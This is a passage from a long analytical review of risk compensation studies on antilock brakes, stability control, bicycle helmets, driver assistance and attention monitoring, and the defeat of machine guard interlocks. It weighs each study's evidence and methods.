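A frightened driver often brakes and jerks the steering wheel at the same time. With ordinary brakes, the front wheels lock and the car slides into whatever is ahead, regardless of the steering. Antilock brakes let the car turn, so it may miss the obstacle but leave the road.

Kahane and Dang explain why this would be worse in the wet. Hard braking uses up much of the tyres' grip on a wet road, so even moderate steering can start a sideways slide, which antilock brakes alone usually can't stop. Cars that hit a tree or pole side-on have usually begun to slide this way. With antilock brakes, fatal crashes of that kind rose by 30% overall and 85% on slippery roads. On dry roads, where the system seldom comes on, fatal run-off-road crashes of all kinds rose by only 4%, which could be due to chance.

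Experiments have not confirmed the explanation. McGehee, Mazzae and colleagues (2000), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake Systems Research Program Task 5, Part 1*, tested 120 drivers in the Iowa Driving Simulator, 80 of them with antilock brakes. After each had driven for about ten minutes, another car pulled out in front of them at a junction. All 120 drivers braked and steered, and 79% braked first. Some steered too much, but few left the road with either kind of brake. McGehee and colleagues also saw no misuse of antilock brakes, and a training video about the brakes did not reduce crashes.

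These results are weaker evidence against the steering explanation than they seem. Suppose that one evasive manoeuvre in 100 ends off the road with ordinary brakes, and that antilock brakes raise that rate by 34%. Among 80 drivers, we would expect about one to leave the road with either type of brakes. A simulator study of this size can detect common mistakes, but the increase is in fatal crashes, and most emergencies don't end in one.

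Of the three explanations, steering best fits the types of crash that increased and the roads where they happened. It doesn't explain why the increase shrank after 1995, so misuse probably played a part in the early years. Kahane and Dang say the cause is unknown.

### Stability control

Electronic stability control uses much of the same hardware as antilock brakes but has a far better safety record. It compares where the driver is steering with where the car is going, and if the two differ, it brakes individual wheels or reduces engine power. It can act before the driver notices a skid, whether or not the driver touches the brake.

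In 2007, Dang compared vehicles that had stability control with the same models that had only antilock brakes. With stability control, fatal run-off-road crashes were 36% lower in cars and 70% lower in light trucks, and all fatal crashes were 14% and 28% lower. Kahane and Dang combine the 36% reduction for cars with their own estimate that antilock brakes alone increase fatal run-off-road crashes by 9%. They calculate that a car with both systems has about 30% fewer of these crashes than a car with neither (1.09 × 0.64 ≈ 0.70). American regulations required stability control on all new cars and light trucks from September 2011.

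These early results, which cover crashes only up to 2004, are strong evidence against the idea that drivers cancel every improvement in handling. The comparison can't show that stability control succeeded because drivers seldom notice it and that antilock brakes failed because drivers did notice them, since the two systems also differ in other ways. Stability control needs no special technique, so drivers can't misuse it as they can a brake pedal. It also corrects the sideways slide that steering on antilock brakes can start. Stability control would therefore be expected to do better under any of the three explanations.

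These figures also don't give a value of f, because they don't show the engineering effect. Researchers could isolate the effect of noticing the system by giving two groups identical cars with stability control and telling only one group about it.

### What a missing benefit means

With the middle of the German forecast, about 12%, and no change in deaths in the American record of fatal crashes, the formula gives an f of −1, which looks like complete compensation. But the forecast was wrong about how ordinary drivers would use the brakes. Drivers who pumped antilock brakes were doing what had worked before, and those who swerved in a panic were doing something that had previously had no effect. Neither group was taking more risks in response to the added protection.

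Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Charging taxi drivers for repairs may make them more careful, but it won't teach them to keep pressing the brake pedal when it shakes. Training may do that, and some cars now add force when the driver brakes too gently. Neither will help much when a careful driver swerves on a wet road, where stability control is the best remedy.

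## Whether helmets make people take more risks

Bicycle helmets should be a cleaner test of risk compensation than antilock brakes, because a helmet takes no skill to use and doesn't change how a bicycle steers or stops. If wearing one makes people ride faster, the most likely reason is that they feel better protected. But arguments about helmets often mix up questions that need different evidence. A helmet may protect the head in a crash even if its wearer rides less carefully, and drivers may treat a cyclist in a helmet differently even if the cyclist rides as before.

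### Protection in a crash

*Investigating Helmet Promotion for Cyclists* (Constant, Messiah and colleagues, 2012) cites a Cochrane Collaboration review of five studies, which concluded that helmets cut the risk of head and brain injuries by 63% to 88%. Cycling UK (2019), a campaign group that opposes helmet laws, objects that a helmet can withstand only minor knocks and falls, not a collision with a fast car or lorry. *Bicycle helmets are associated with fewer and less severe head injuries* (2024) suggests that this may be too pessimistic. It compared cyclists admitted to a major Norwegian trauma centre, where few people arrive after a minor knock. Those with helmets had fewer head injuries and needed fewer operations on the skull or brain, though the difference in deaths was not statistically significant.

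Crash studies like these can't show whether helmet wearers crash more often. Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2019), in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, think that such studies underestimate the benefit of helmets, because helmet wearers tend to be careful people who crash less. This doesn't follow, because if careful people would have avoided those crashes without helmets too, the helmets didn't prevent them.

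### Riding with and without a helmet

*Risk compensation and bicycle helmets* (Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg, 2011) describes an experiment in Oslo in which 35 volunteers rode 400 metres downhill, once with a helmet and once without. People who normally wore a helmet rode more slowly without one and said the ride felt riskier. People who didn't normally wear one rode at the same speed either way.

The researchers also measured heart rate variability, which falls under stress. It had fallen in nine people who watched a thriller, but on the hill it didn't change whether or not the cyclists wore a helmet. Fyhri and Phillips repeated the experiment in 2013 with 27 cyclists, who all steered with one hand to make any difference larger. The speeds followed the same pattern, and this time the habitual wearers also showed more strain without a helmet.

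Both research teams saw support for risk compensation in their results. Esmaeilikia and colleagues reasonably disagree, because slowing down when a helmet comes off is not the same as speeding up when it goes on. Suppose a habitual wearer rides down the hill at 22 km/h with a helmet and 20 km/h without. Perhaps she rode at 20 km/h until she bought the helmet, and then gradually sped up. Or she may always have ridden at 22 km/h, but after years in a helmet she feels exposed without it and slows down. In the first case the helmet has made her riding less safe, and in the second it hasn't. Both histories would produce the same result in the experiments.

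A better test is to give helmets to people who don't usually wear them, provided they have time to get used to wearing one. For *Still no risk compensation for bicycle helmets* (2016), Sundfør, Fyhri and colleagues recruited about 40 such cyclists to ride a 2.4 km descent with and without a helmet. The cyclists then wore a helmet on another route for an hour and a half to two hours and repeated the descent. They rode no faster than practice on the hill would explain. According to Esmaeilikia and colleagues, the later published version covers 31 riders, whose average speeds with and without a helmet differed by 0.3 km/h on the repeated descents. The margin of error allows for a difference of about 1 km/h in either direction.

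A new helmet doesn't seem to make people speed up straight away. But two hours is a short time to form a habit, and the researchers in these experiments didn't follow new wearers for months.

### Who wears a helmet, and when

A trial in Bordeaux seemed to find compensation over a longer period. The researchers lent bicycles to 1,798 people for at least four months and chose at random who would get a free helmet, a brochure about helmets, both or neither. Cameras at five places in the city measured riders' speed. Messiah, Constant and colleagues (2012) report in *Risk Compensation* that men averaged 19.2 km/h with a helmet and 16.8 km/h without. Women rode at about the same speed either way. The researchers thought men were compensating, but not enough to cancel the helmet's protection.

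Radun, Radun and colleagues (2018) reject this conclusion in another paper called *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*. The trial assigned free helmets at random, but riders decided when to wear them. A man might ride slowly to work without a helmet, to avoid arriving sweaty, and wear one for a long, fast ride at the weekend. His helmeted rides would be faster even if the helmet had no effect on how he rode. The trial also had no record of how fast anyone rode before it began.

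Comparing everyone offered a helmet with everyone not offered one would avoid this problem, but hardly anyone wore the helmets. Riders wore one in 99 of the 2,621 recordings, and 84 of those were of people who had received a helmet free. If about half the recordings were of people in the groups given helmets, those groups wore them on roughly 6% of rides. Even if wearing a helmet added 2.4 km/h to a rider's speed, the average speed of those groups would rise by only about 0.15 km/h, far too little to detect.

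In a German study, Schleinitz et al. (2018) fitted sensors and cameras to the bicycles of 76 people and recorded 3,416 trips over four weeks. According to Esmaeilikia and colleagues' summary of the results, people rode faster on trips with a helmet, but those trips were also longer. Once trip length and other factors were taken into account, the helmet made no difference to speed.

Studies of skiers conflict in a similar way. In 2005, Shealy and colleagues reported that skiers and snowboarders with helmets went about 5 km/h faster than those without. In 2007, Scott and colleagues asked people about their own behaviour on the slopes and found no sign that helmet wearers took more risks.

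Self-selection could produce either result, even if helmets don't change anyone's speed. Suppose a fifth of the skiers at a resort are experts who ski at 50 km/h, and everyone else skis at 40 km/h. If 60% of the experts and 20% of the others wear helmets, the average helmet wearer is about 3 km/h faster than the average skier without one. If those percentages are swapped, the average helmet wearer is nearly 3 km/h slower.

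The mix of wearers can also change quickly. Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues (2019), in *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control*, recall that helmet sales in Germany rose steeply after a skiing accident in which a well-known politician wearing a helmet survived and the other person, who had no helmet, died. Many of the new buyers were presumably nervous. A study of the same slopes before and after might find more caution among helmet wearers only because cautious people had started wearing helmets.

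### Helmets in the laboratory

Gamble and Walker avoided self-selection in the study of people who thought their helmet was only a mount for an eye tracker. They assigned 80 people at random to wear a helmet or a baseball cap, then had them inflate 30 balloons on a computer screen. Each pump earned pretend money, but each balloon would burst at a random point between 1 and 128 pumps, and people lost the money from any balloon that burst. On balloons that didn't burst, people in helmets averaged 40 pumps and people in caps averaged 31.

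Gamble and Walker suggest that a helmet makes people think of safety and so makes them bolder in general, even where it can't protect them. But being bolder in this game can also raise a player's earnings, whereas jumping a red light doesn't improve a cyclist's odds. The best strategy is to stop at 64 pumps, and someone who always stopped at 40 would earn about 17% more than someone who always stopped at 31.

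Radun and Lajunen, in *Bicycle helmets and the experimenter effect*, point out that the experimenters knew the study's purpose and spent time fitting the headgear, so they could have unintentionally conveyed what they expected. The helmet group also scored higher on a questionnaire about liking thrills and new experiences, and this difference was larger than the one in the balloon game. The questionnaire is supposed to measure a lasting trait, and it would be odd for a helmet to change that within minutes. The two groups may therefore have differed from the start, although random assignment makes a difference that large unlikely.

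Schmidt and colleagues tried to replicate the finding with 40 people and a different game. One option paid either 11 cents or nothing, with equal chances. The other paid the same on average but varied less, for example paying either 5 or 6 cents. People in helmets did not choose the riskier option more often overall. They chose it about half the time regardless of the alternative, while people without helmets avoided it more when the alternative was safer. When the alternative paid 5 or 6 cents, the helmet group chose the riskier option 49% of the time, compared with 26% for the group without helmets.

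Schmidt and colleagues also recorded brain activity and found a weaker signal of cognitive control, the ability to keep one's behaviour in line with one's goals, in the helmet group. They conclude that a helmet makes people less sensitive to differences in risk. However, the strength of the signal was unrelated to how often a person chose the risky option. Discomfort may also have distracted the helmet group, who wore a shower cap and a bulky helmet over the electrodes, while the other group wore only the electrodes. The study failed to replicate the original difference in thrill-seeking, and its new, different result needs to be replicated.

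### Counting the studies

Esmaeilikia and colleagues systematically reviewed 23 studies with data on helmets and risky behaviour. By their count, 18 did not support risk compensation, three had mixed results and two supported it. In ten, helmet wearers behaved more safely than other cyclists.

The count is less decisive than it sounds. Only three of the studies, all Norwegian, measured how the same people rode without a helmet and then with one. The review counts all three as not supporting risk compensation, although the researchers in two of them thought they had found it. Many of the other studies compared different people. In San Francisco, for example, 37% of helmeted cyclists in collisions with motor vehicles were at fault, compared with 55% of those without helmets. The difference is probably due to more careful cyclists choosing to wear helmets, so it is weak evidence of how wearing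 one changes a person's riding.

The support for compensation is even weaker, because neither of the two supportive studies measured how a helmet affects cycling. One is the balloon experiment, and the other is about how drivers behave. A survey cited in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023) did find that cyclists who said they always wore a helmet got into risky situations more often than those who said they didn't wear one. But people who always wear a helmet may ride more, or in heavier traffic.

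On this evidence, a large and immediate change in riding is unlikely. A small change that develops over months is still possible.

### How closely drivers pass

A safety device can also lose part of its benefit because other people respond to it. For *Drivers overtaking bicyclists* (2007), Walker fitted a bicycle with an ultrasonic distance sensor and rode it through Salisbury and Bristol, sometimes with a helmet and sometimes without. Across 2,355 overtaking vehicles, drivers passed an average of 8.5 cm closer when he wore the helmet. They left more space when he wore a long wig and looked like a woman from behind. Walker suggested that drivers think a cyclist in a helmet is at less risk.

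Walker put his data online, and Olivier and Walter (2013) reanalysed them in *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing*. Part of the 8.5 cm difference came from where Walker rode. Drivers left the most room when he was 25 cm from the kerb, and at that distance he recorded 426 passes without a helmet but only 244 with one. After adjusting for his position, vehicle size and city, the difference was 5.8 cm.

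Olivier and Walter then asked how often drivers came within one metre, a common minimum in safety advice and law. This happened in 5.2% of passes with the helmet and 4.1% without, a difference that could be due to chance. With a threshold of 1.5 or 2 metres, the difference was statistically significant. They concluded that helmets don't lead to close passing, and that the size of Walker's sample made a trivial difference look important.

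In *Bicycle helmet wearing is associated with closer overtaking by drivers*, Walker and Robinson (2019) replied that using a single cut-off discards most of the information, that a slightly different cut-off would reverse the conclusion, and that there were too few close passes to detect an effect. They found that, overall, drivers passed closer to helmeted riders by about a fifth of a standard deviation. This could matter if near misses and collisions lie on a continuum.

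Walker and Robinson are right about the one-metre cut-off. Olivier and Walter themselves calculated that detecting a small effect there would take about 14,000 passes, six times as many as Walker had. A large sample also doesn't make false alarms more likely, although it can reveal differences too small to matter. But Walker and Robinson have not shown that the shift in passing distance is dangerous. The difference was clearest among drivers who left more than two metres, and only 13 vehicles came within 75 cm, too few to tell whether helmets affect the passes that nearly hit the cyclist.

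Another problem is that Walker was both the researcher and the cyclist. Radun and Lajunen suggest that he could have moved his head more when bareheaded, so that drivers thought he was about to turn and gave him more room. They call this speculation, but using a rider who didn't know the hypothesis could have ruled it out. *The safety of bicycles being overtaken by cars*, a review of such studies, concludes that a cyclist's perceived characteristics, apart from gender, have little effect on passing distance.

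Even if the effect is real, helmets would probably keep most of their benefit. After adjustment, the odds of a pass within one metre were 13% higher with a helmet. If all crashes rose by 13%, which is surely too many, and a helmet prevented 63% of head injuries in a crash, head injuries would still fall by 58%, and f would be about −0.08. At the top of the margin of error, where the odds are 68% higher, f would be −0.4. Injuries to arms and legs would rise by 13% or 68%, since helmets don't protect them.

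### Helmet laws and the amount of cycling

A helmet law can also change how much people cycle, which makes injury figures hard to interpret. In this invented example, a region has 1,000 head injuries and 2,000 arm and leg injuries a year before its law. The percentages of head injuries prevented are averages over all cyclists.

| What happens after the law | Distance cycled (million km) | Head injuries | Arm and leg injuries |
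|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Helmets do nothing and people cycle 30% less | 70 | 700 | 1,400 |
| Helmets prevent 30% of head injuries | 100 | 700 | 2,000 |
| Helmets prevent 30%, people cycle 30% less and crash 43% more per km | 70 | 700 | 2,000 |
| Helmets prevent 20% and people cycle 25% more | 125 | 1,000 | 2,500 |

Head injuries fall by 30% in three of the four outcomes, but cyclists are safer per kilometre in only one of those three. Cyclists are safer in the last row, although the figures don't show it.

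Researchers sometimes use other injuries as a check, since less cycling should reduce those too. This check detects the useless helmets in the second row but not the full offset in the fourth, where f is −1. The injury figures there are identical to those of a successful law, so only the distance cycled can distinguish the two cases.

Sources disagree about how much cycling falls after a helmet law takes effect. Cycling UK says it usually drops by 30% or more where police enforce the law, and by more than that among teenagers, and argues that the lost exercise shortens more lives than helmets could save. A University of New South Wales review described in DriveSmartBC's *Bicycle Helmet Use* found 13 studies that did not support a reduction in cycling, eight with mixed results and two that supported it. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* (2023), a review of earlier meta-analyses,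 says cycling may fall but the fall doesn't necessarily last.

The effect of a helmet law also depends on who stops cycling because of it. road.cc, a cycling news site, reports a survey of 1,504 Norwegian bicycle owners by Fyhri, Bjørnskau and Backer-Grøndahl. They found one group who ride fast and own a lot of equipment, including helmets, and a more traditional group who own little equipment. A law would mostly put off the traditional riders, who may be the safest.

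Suppose each group rides 50 million km a year, and that the traditional riders have 5 head injuries per million km and the fast riders 15. If the law cuts the traditional riders' distance to 20 million km, but helmets prevent no injuries and nobody rides differently, total head injuries fall from 1,000 to 850 while the rate rises from 10 to 12.1 per million km. An analyst looking only at the total would credit the law with a 15% benefit, and one looking only at the rate might blame risk compensation for a 21% increase. Both would be wrong, because the changes come entirely from the traditional riders cycling less.

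Esmaeilikia and colleagues describe a more direct observation from New South Wales, which has the same problem. When a law there raised helmet wearing among people aged 16 and over from 25% to 77%, cyclists obeyed traffic rules slightly more often. That is some evidence against compensation, since about half of the riders had started wearing a helmet. But the people who gave up cycling rather than wear one may have been the ones who ignored red lights. To rule this out, researchers would need to follow the same cyclists from before the law to after it, including those who stopped riding.

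## How drivers adapt to driver assistance systems

The best helmet experiment gave new wearers about two hours to change how they rode. Researchers have watched drivers for much longer, by lending people cars with cameras inside and recording a month of ordinary driving. In two of three groups that drove the same Volvo model, people were less distracted with the assistance on than off for the first two weeks, but more distracted with it on for the next two. A carmaker that tested the system only when drivers first used it would probably have reported that it improved attention.

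### What each system leaves to the driver

| System | What it does | What it leaves to the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Holds a chosen speed and slows down to keep a gap to the vehicle ahead | Choosing the speed, steering, and spotting hazards |
| Lane centring | Steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane | Watching the road and taking over when the system can't cope |
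| Automatic emergency braking | Brakes when a collision is about to happen | All ordinary driving, and emergencies beyond the system's limits |
| Attention monitoring | Checks for signs of attention and issues reminders | Paying attention |

Partial automation systems, such as Volvo's Pilot Assist and Tesla's Autopilot, combine adaptive cruise control with lane centring. The car can travel for miles without input, but the driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over.

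No sensor can measure a driver's attention directly, so monitoring systems rely on signs such as hands on the wheel or eyes on the road. Many cars use a torque sensor, which registers only turning force, so it gives the same reading for hands resting lightly on the wheel as for no hands. If the signs are missing, the car shows a reminder and then adds sounds. Some cars eventually slow down and lock the driver out of the assistance system.

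### Speeding with cruise control

For *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering* (2022), Monfort, Reagan and colleagues lent 40 drivers in the Boston area either a Volvo or a Range Rover for about four weeks. The probability of speeding was 77% in manual driving, 95% with adaptive cruise control and 96% with both adaptive cruise control and lane centring. When drivers sped, they also went slightly further over the limit with the systems on.

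Where the limit was 55 mph, the difference was a little more than 1 mph. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021) estimates that this is enough to raise the risk of a fatal crash by about 10%. The estimate comes from a standard formula rather than crash data, and it ignores the system's other effects. At its default settings, adaptive cruise control keeps a longer gap than most drivers do, and it seems to reduce lane changes, so it could still make driving safer overall.

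Part of the increase in speeding may have occurred without drivers raising their average speed. A driver who averages 62 mph in a 60 mph zone drifts above and below the limit, while cruise control set to 62 mph stays above it. This can't explain all of the increase, because it would make speeders exceed the limit by less with cruise control, and they exceeded it by more. The buttons may also have contributed, because both cars let drivers change the set speed in steps of 5 mph. If so, a different button might recover some of the lost safety without changing how drivers feel about risk.

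Gershon, Noonan and Lenneman (2025), in *The Impact of Electrification and Partial Automation on Driver Speeding Behavior*, found a similar pattern in Teslas and Cadillacs. Their 24 drivers covered about 38,000 miles, and they sped for longer and at slightly higher speeds when using partial automation. The Tesla drivers also exceeded the limit by more than the Cadillac drivers did on residential roads and highways, but only after their first week. That difference may come from the Tesla being electric rather than from the automation.

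### Distraction over four weeks

In *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues studied 29 drivers who each had a Volvo with Pilot Assist for four weeks. Analysts watched video of the drivers for tasks that need the eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming. The table gives the percentage of highway driving time that drivers spent on these tasks.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
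|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 18.0 | 7.9 |

Groups A and B were cautious with Pilot Assist at first, but their distraction later more than tripled. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start.

The last column is a reason to be cautious about the tripling. The evidence for groups A and B in the second half of the study comes from a total of 1.6 hours of driving by 20 people. In group B, distracted time totaled about nine minutes, which one or two people eating a meal could have produced. The rise in total distraction was statistically significant in group B but not in group A.

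IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* gives a more dramatic figure with the same weakness. It reports that drivers used to Pilot Assist were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with it on as when driving manually. That result came from an earlier analysis of group A. In the later data, group A had both hands off the wheel for less than four minutes (6.2%) of an hour with Pilot Assist.

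The data from Group C cover far more driving. In the first two weeks, the group's drivers were clearly more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. In the last two weeks the gap was smaller, partly because the drivers had also become more distracted when driving manually, and it could have been due to chance.

Group C may have skipped the cautious stage because drivers adapt according to how much they use the system, not how long they have had it. After two weeks, the average driver in group C had two hours of highway experience with Pilot Assist, while the average driver in group A had about 16 minutes after a month. But the researchers also emphasized the system's benefits more when they trained group C, and by then Volvo had updated the software twice. One of the updates kept the automatic steering on in more places. The study can't separate these explanations, but anyone planning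 a trial should probably set its length in hours of use as well as weeks.

The extra distraction looks like risk compensation, because many drivers believe it is safer to do other things when the system is on. Boredom may also contribute, which would fit Fuller's task-difficulty model.

### Learning when the reminder comes

Drivers also adapt to the attention monitoring meant to limit this kind of distraction. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) gave a Tesla Model 3 to 14 people who had never used partial automation and recorded them for a month. The participants drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on.

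The cars used a torque sensor in the steering wheel as an indirect measure of the driver's attention. When the sensor detected no torque for a while, the screen silently showed a message and a flashing blue light. If the driver did not respond, a tone sounded within about 15 seconds. If the driver still did not respond, more tones followed, and then the car slowed down and Autopilot stayed off for the rest of the trip.

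Over the month, reminders that ended at the silent stage rose 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while reminders that went beyond it fell 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers had learned how long they could wait before the tone sounded. They put their hands back on the wheel no faster in week 4 than in week 1, but they took them off again about a second sooner after the reminder stopped.

In the video from around the silent reminders, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the last, and the share they spent on tasks unrelated to driving rose by 9 points. Counting only the audible alerts would have suggested that drivers had become much more attentive, which the video doesn't support.

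The 26% increase in reminders understates the change in drivers' behavior. In week 1, drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of reminders, so the sensor was mostly failing to detect a light touch. By week 4, that share had fallen to 43%. If the reminders that analysts couldn't code followed the same pattern, reminders to drivers with both hands off the wheel rose from about 53 to about 190 per 1,000 miles.

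The evidence on where drivers looked is less alarming. The share of time they spent looking down or over their shoulders rose by 9 percentage points, but the share spent looking at the car's screen fell by 8, so they watched the road almost as much as before. The researchers analysed video only from around the reminders, so they don't know how attention changed over whole trips. They also don't know whether the drivers had finished adapting after four weeks.

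The stronger penalty seems to have worked better. Lockouts fell from nine in week 1 to one in week 4, though a single driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Mueller and colleagues suggest starting reminders earlier, escalating them faster and taking account of how often a driver has needed them. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, institute president David Harkey says that people will nudge the wheel every few seconds if they learn from the car that this counts as paying attention.

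Letting drivers share the steering may also help keep them engaged. Some systems switch off when the driver makes a small steering correction, while others stay on. In a survey described in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners of cars with systems that stay on were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. Survey answers are weaker evidence than video, and the difference may partly reflect who buys each kind of car.

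### Tricking the sensor, and Tesla's recall

Drivers in the Tesla study stopped 126 of the 3,858 reminders by moving the wheel with a knee or another body part. This is a mild form of defeat, because it tricks a sensor meant to detect hands. Tugging the wheel by hand whenever the light flashes is not defeat, although it may restore no more attention than using a knee. An inspector looking for tape, as at the Kansas bagging machine, would find no evidence of either behavior.

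A light touch on the wheel doesn't fool cameras that monitor the driver's face, but drivers can interfere with them in other ways. In a September 2026 letter reported in Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards with the camera obstructed, or with drivers using sunglasses or hats to prevent detection. The letter cites 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. The videos show that the safeguards can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

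NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 and identified at least 13 fatal crashes. It took its concerns to Tesla in October 2023, and on 12 December Tesla filed a recall of about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. Tesla's filing accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot investigation closed recall query opened*, the update's measures included suspending automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to show sustained attention.

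By January 2026, 98.8% of the recalled cars (2,007,492 of 2,031,220) had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an excellent result for a recall, but the figure shows only that the update was installed.

In 2024, NHTSA opened a recall query to investigate whether the update works. It notified Tesla that May in *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports at least 20 crashes involving updated cars, but this is weak evidence without an estimate of how many crashes the old software would have allowed. NHTSA's own test is better evidence because it compared the two versions directly. With the cabin camera covered, the agency could find no difference in when the warnings began. The query appears to still be open.

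The United States has been slow to set standards for how these systems should keep drivers attentive. Mueller and colleagues noted in 2024 that NHTSA's guidance on designing driver assistance displays and controls was almost a decade out of date. IIHS had begun to rate carmakers' safeguards itself, hoping that poor ratings would push the companies to improve them.

### The evidence for emergency braking

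Automatic emergency braking has a better record. *Real World Effects of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), from the German insurers' accident research group UDV, cites American insurance studies that found considerably fewer claims for cars with the system, for every manufacturer examined. Claim rates cover all insured cars, so they reflect the effect of any change in how people drive.

UDV's own analysis is less convincing. It used 3,027 German crashes from 2011 to 2022, each involving injury and at least €15,000 in costs. Collisions with a vehicle moving ahead or waiting made up a quarter of crashes when no car had emergency braking and 12.5% when every car had it.

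The way UDV grouped the crashes could produce this difference even if the brakes did nothing. A collision between two cars enters the second group only if both have emergency braking, while a crash with a pedestrian needs just one equipped car. Suppose that a fifth of cars have a useless system. Of 1,000 crashes, 250 are rear-end collisions, 350 are other two-car collisions and 400 involve one car. We would expect this:

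| | Rear-end | Other two-car | One car | Rear-end share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No car has the system | 160 | 224 | 320 | 23% |
| Every car has the system | 10 | 14 | 80 | 10% |

UDV avoids this problem in its analysis of two-party rear-end collisions, where it sorts the individual cars by equipment. In these collisions, 68% of cars with emergency braking had braked before impact, compared with 42% of cars without it, a statistically significant difference. There were also fewer deaths and serious injuries, but this could be due to chance. Crashes in which another vehicle had suddenly cut in made up a larger share of the collisions involving cars with emergency braking, probably because the system has too little time and distance to prevent them.

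UDV's data included only 12 crashes in which a car with emergency braking hit a pedestrian or cyclist. Seven of them happened while the car was turning, a situation that European consumer tests did not cover until 2020. Turning traffic is still difficult for new cars. Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026) reports that four 2026 models tested by AAA, the American motoring organisation, all avoided a collision in the standard junction tests, but three failed when another vehicle turned into their path. Better driver behaviour would not remove these engineering limits.

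Maheshri and Winston reject most research based on crash records, but they accept that even low levels of automated safety technology can reduce crashes and deaths. They cite their 2025 study with Yu, which examined features that carmakers rolled out in stages across trim levels. This allows researchers to compare versions of the same model with and without a feature. However, buyers choose their trim level, and the more expensive version may attract a different kind of driver.

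The European Union has required automatic emergency braking on all newly registered cars since July 2024, and since July 2026 the system must also respond to pedestrians and cyclists. In the United States, 20 carmakers have met the last target of a voluntary commitment, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). The commitment sets a low standard, since a system qualifies if it cuts the car's speed by 10 mph in one of two low-speed tests. A much stricter federal rule, covering speeds up to 62 mph and pedestrians in the dark, takes effect in 2029, but NHTSA wants to postpone it to 2031.

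### Why emergency systems may keep more of their benefit

IIHS (2024) found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. The clearest data came from BMW and Nissan cars. IIHS president David Harkey called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". According to an April 2026 report in Claims Journal, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, had reached a similar view of hands-free systems.

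Adaptation may explain the contrast with emergency braking. A driver who uses lane centring for an hour sees it handle many bends and learns that nothing bad happens after a glance at a phone. The zero-risk model predicts that such experience will shrink the safety margin. Emergency braking seldom acts, so drivers have few chances to learn this from it, and it doesn't free their hands or eyes for anything else. Like stability control, it still works when the driver is distracted, which is when lane centring most needs supervision.

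But the benefit may be missing simply because people don't use partial automation enough. IIHS's *Is automation used where it's intended?* raises this possibility, and the Volvo study shows how large the problem could be. Its drivers had Pilot Assist on for 31.5 of 138.8 highway hours, or 23%. About a third of American driving is on highways, so at that rate the system would be on for about 8% of all miles. If crashes were spread evenly over all miles, a system that halved the crash rate whenever it was on would prevent only 4% of crashes, and one that doubled the rate would add 8%. Either effect could easily be too small to detect in crash records.

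People use partial automation on highways, which are already the safest roads, so there are fewer deaths to prevent. In cars that already have emergency braking, lane centring can prevent only some of the remaining crashes. Partial automation may therefore have had only a small safety benefit to begin with, leaving little for riskier driving to offset.

The data therefore show that emergency braking has a benefit, but not that drivers offset less of it. None of these studies recorded how people drove before and after getting emergency braking. If drivers followed a little more closely because they trusted it, the claim rates would still show a benefit, but a smaller one than if they had driven as before. To compare the two kinds of system fairly, researchers would need the engineering effect of each, crash rates for all cars sold with and without each system, and recordings of driving that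 continue well past the first month.

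## How often operators defeat interlocks, and why

A driver who stops a Tesla's reminder with a knee fools the sensor briefly, but a factory worker who fools the sensor on a machine guard can remove the protection for months, including for everyone else who uses the machine. In a German study from 2006, safety specialists and others estimated that more than a third of protective devices on machines were out of action at least some of the time. Nobody has counted, so the true figure could be quite different. The reasons for defeat are better established, and most have to do with getting the job done.

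### How people fool a guard interlock

A common type of interlock on a machine door has two parts, a switch on the frame and a metal tongue on the door. Closing the door pushes the tongue into the switch, which lets the machine run. Opening the door pulls the tongue out, which cuts power to the dangerous moving parts. Some doors also have a lock that holds them shut until those parts have stopped.

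The switch responds to the tongue regardless of the door's position, so a worker who pushes a spare tongue into the slot can run the machine with the door open. Inspectors found this often in the 202 cases they documented for the 2006 study by DGUV, the German accident insurers' association. Other workers had bridged the switch electrically or removed it. About three-quarters of the defeats needed no specially made or purchased tool or key, and the average defeat took 12 minutes. About 90% were quick to undo, which would let workers restore the interlock before an inspection.

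The European standard for interlocks already required that nobody could defeat them "in a simple manner", meaning by hand or with something like a screw, a key or a coin. A draft amendment in 2005 added spare tongues and ordinary screwdrivers to the list. The machines in the study were not especially old, as 58% of those with a known year of construction dated from 1995 or later.

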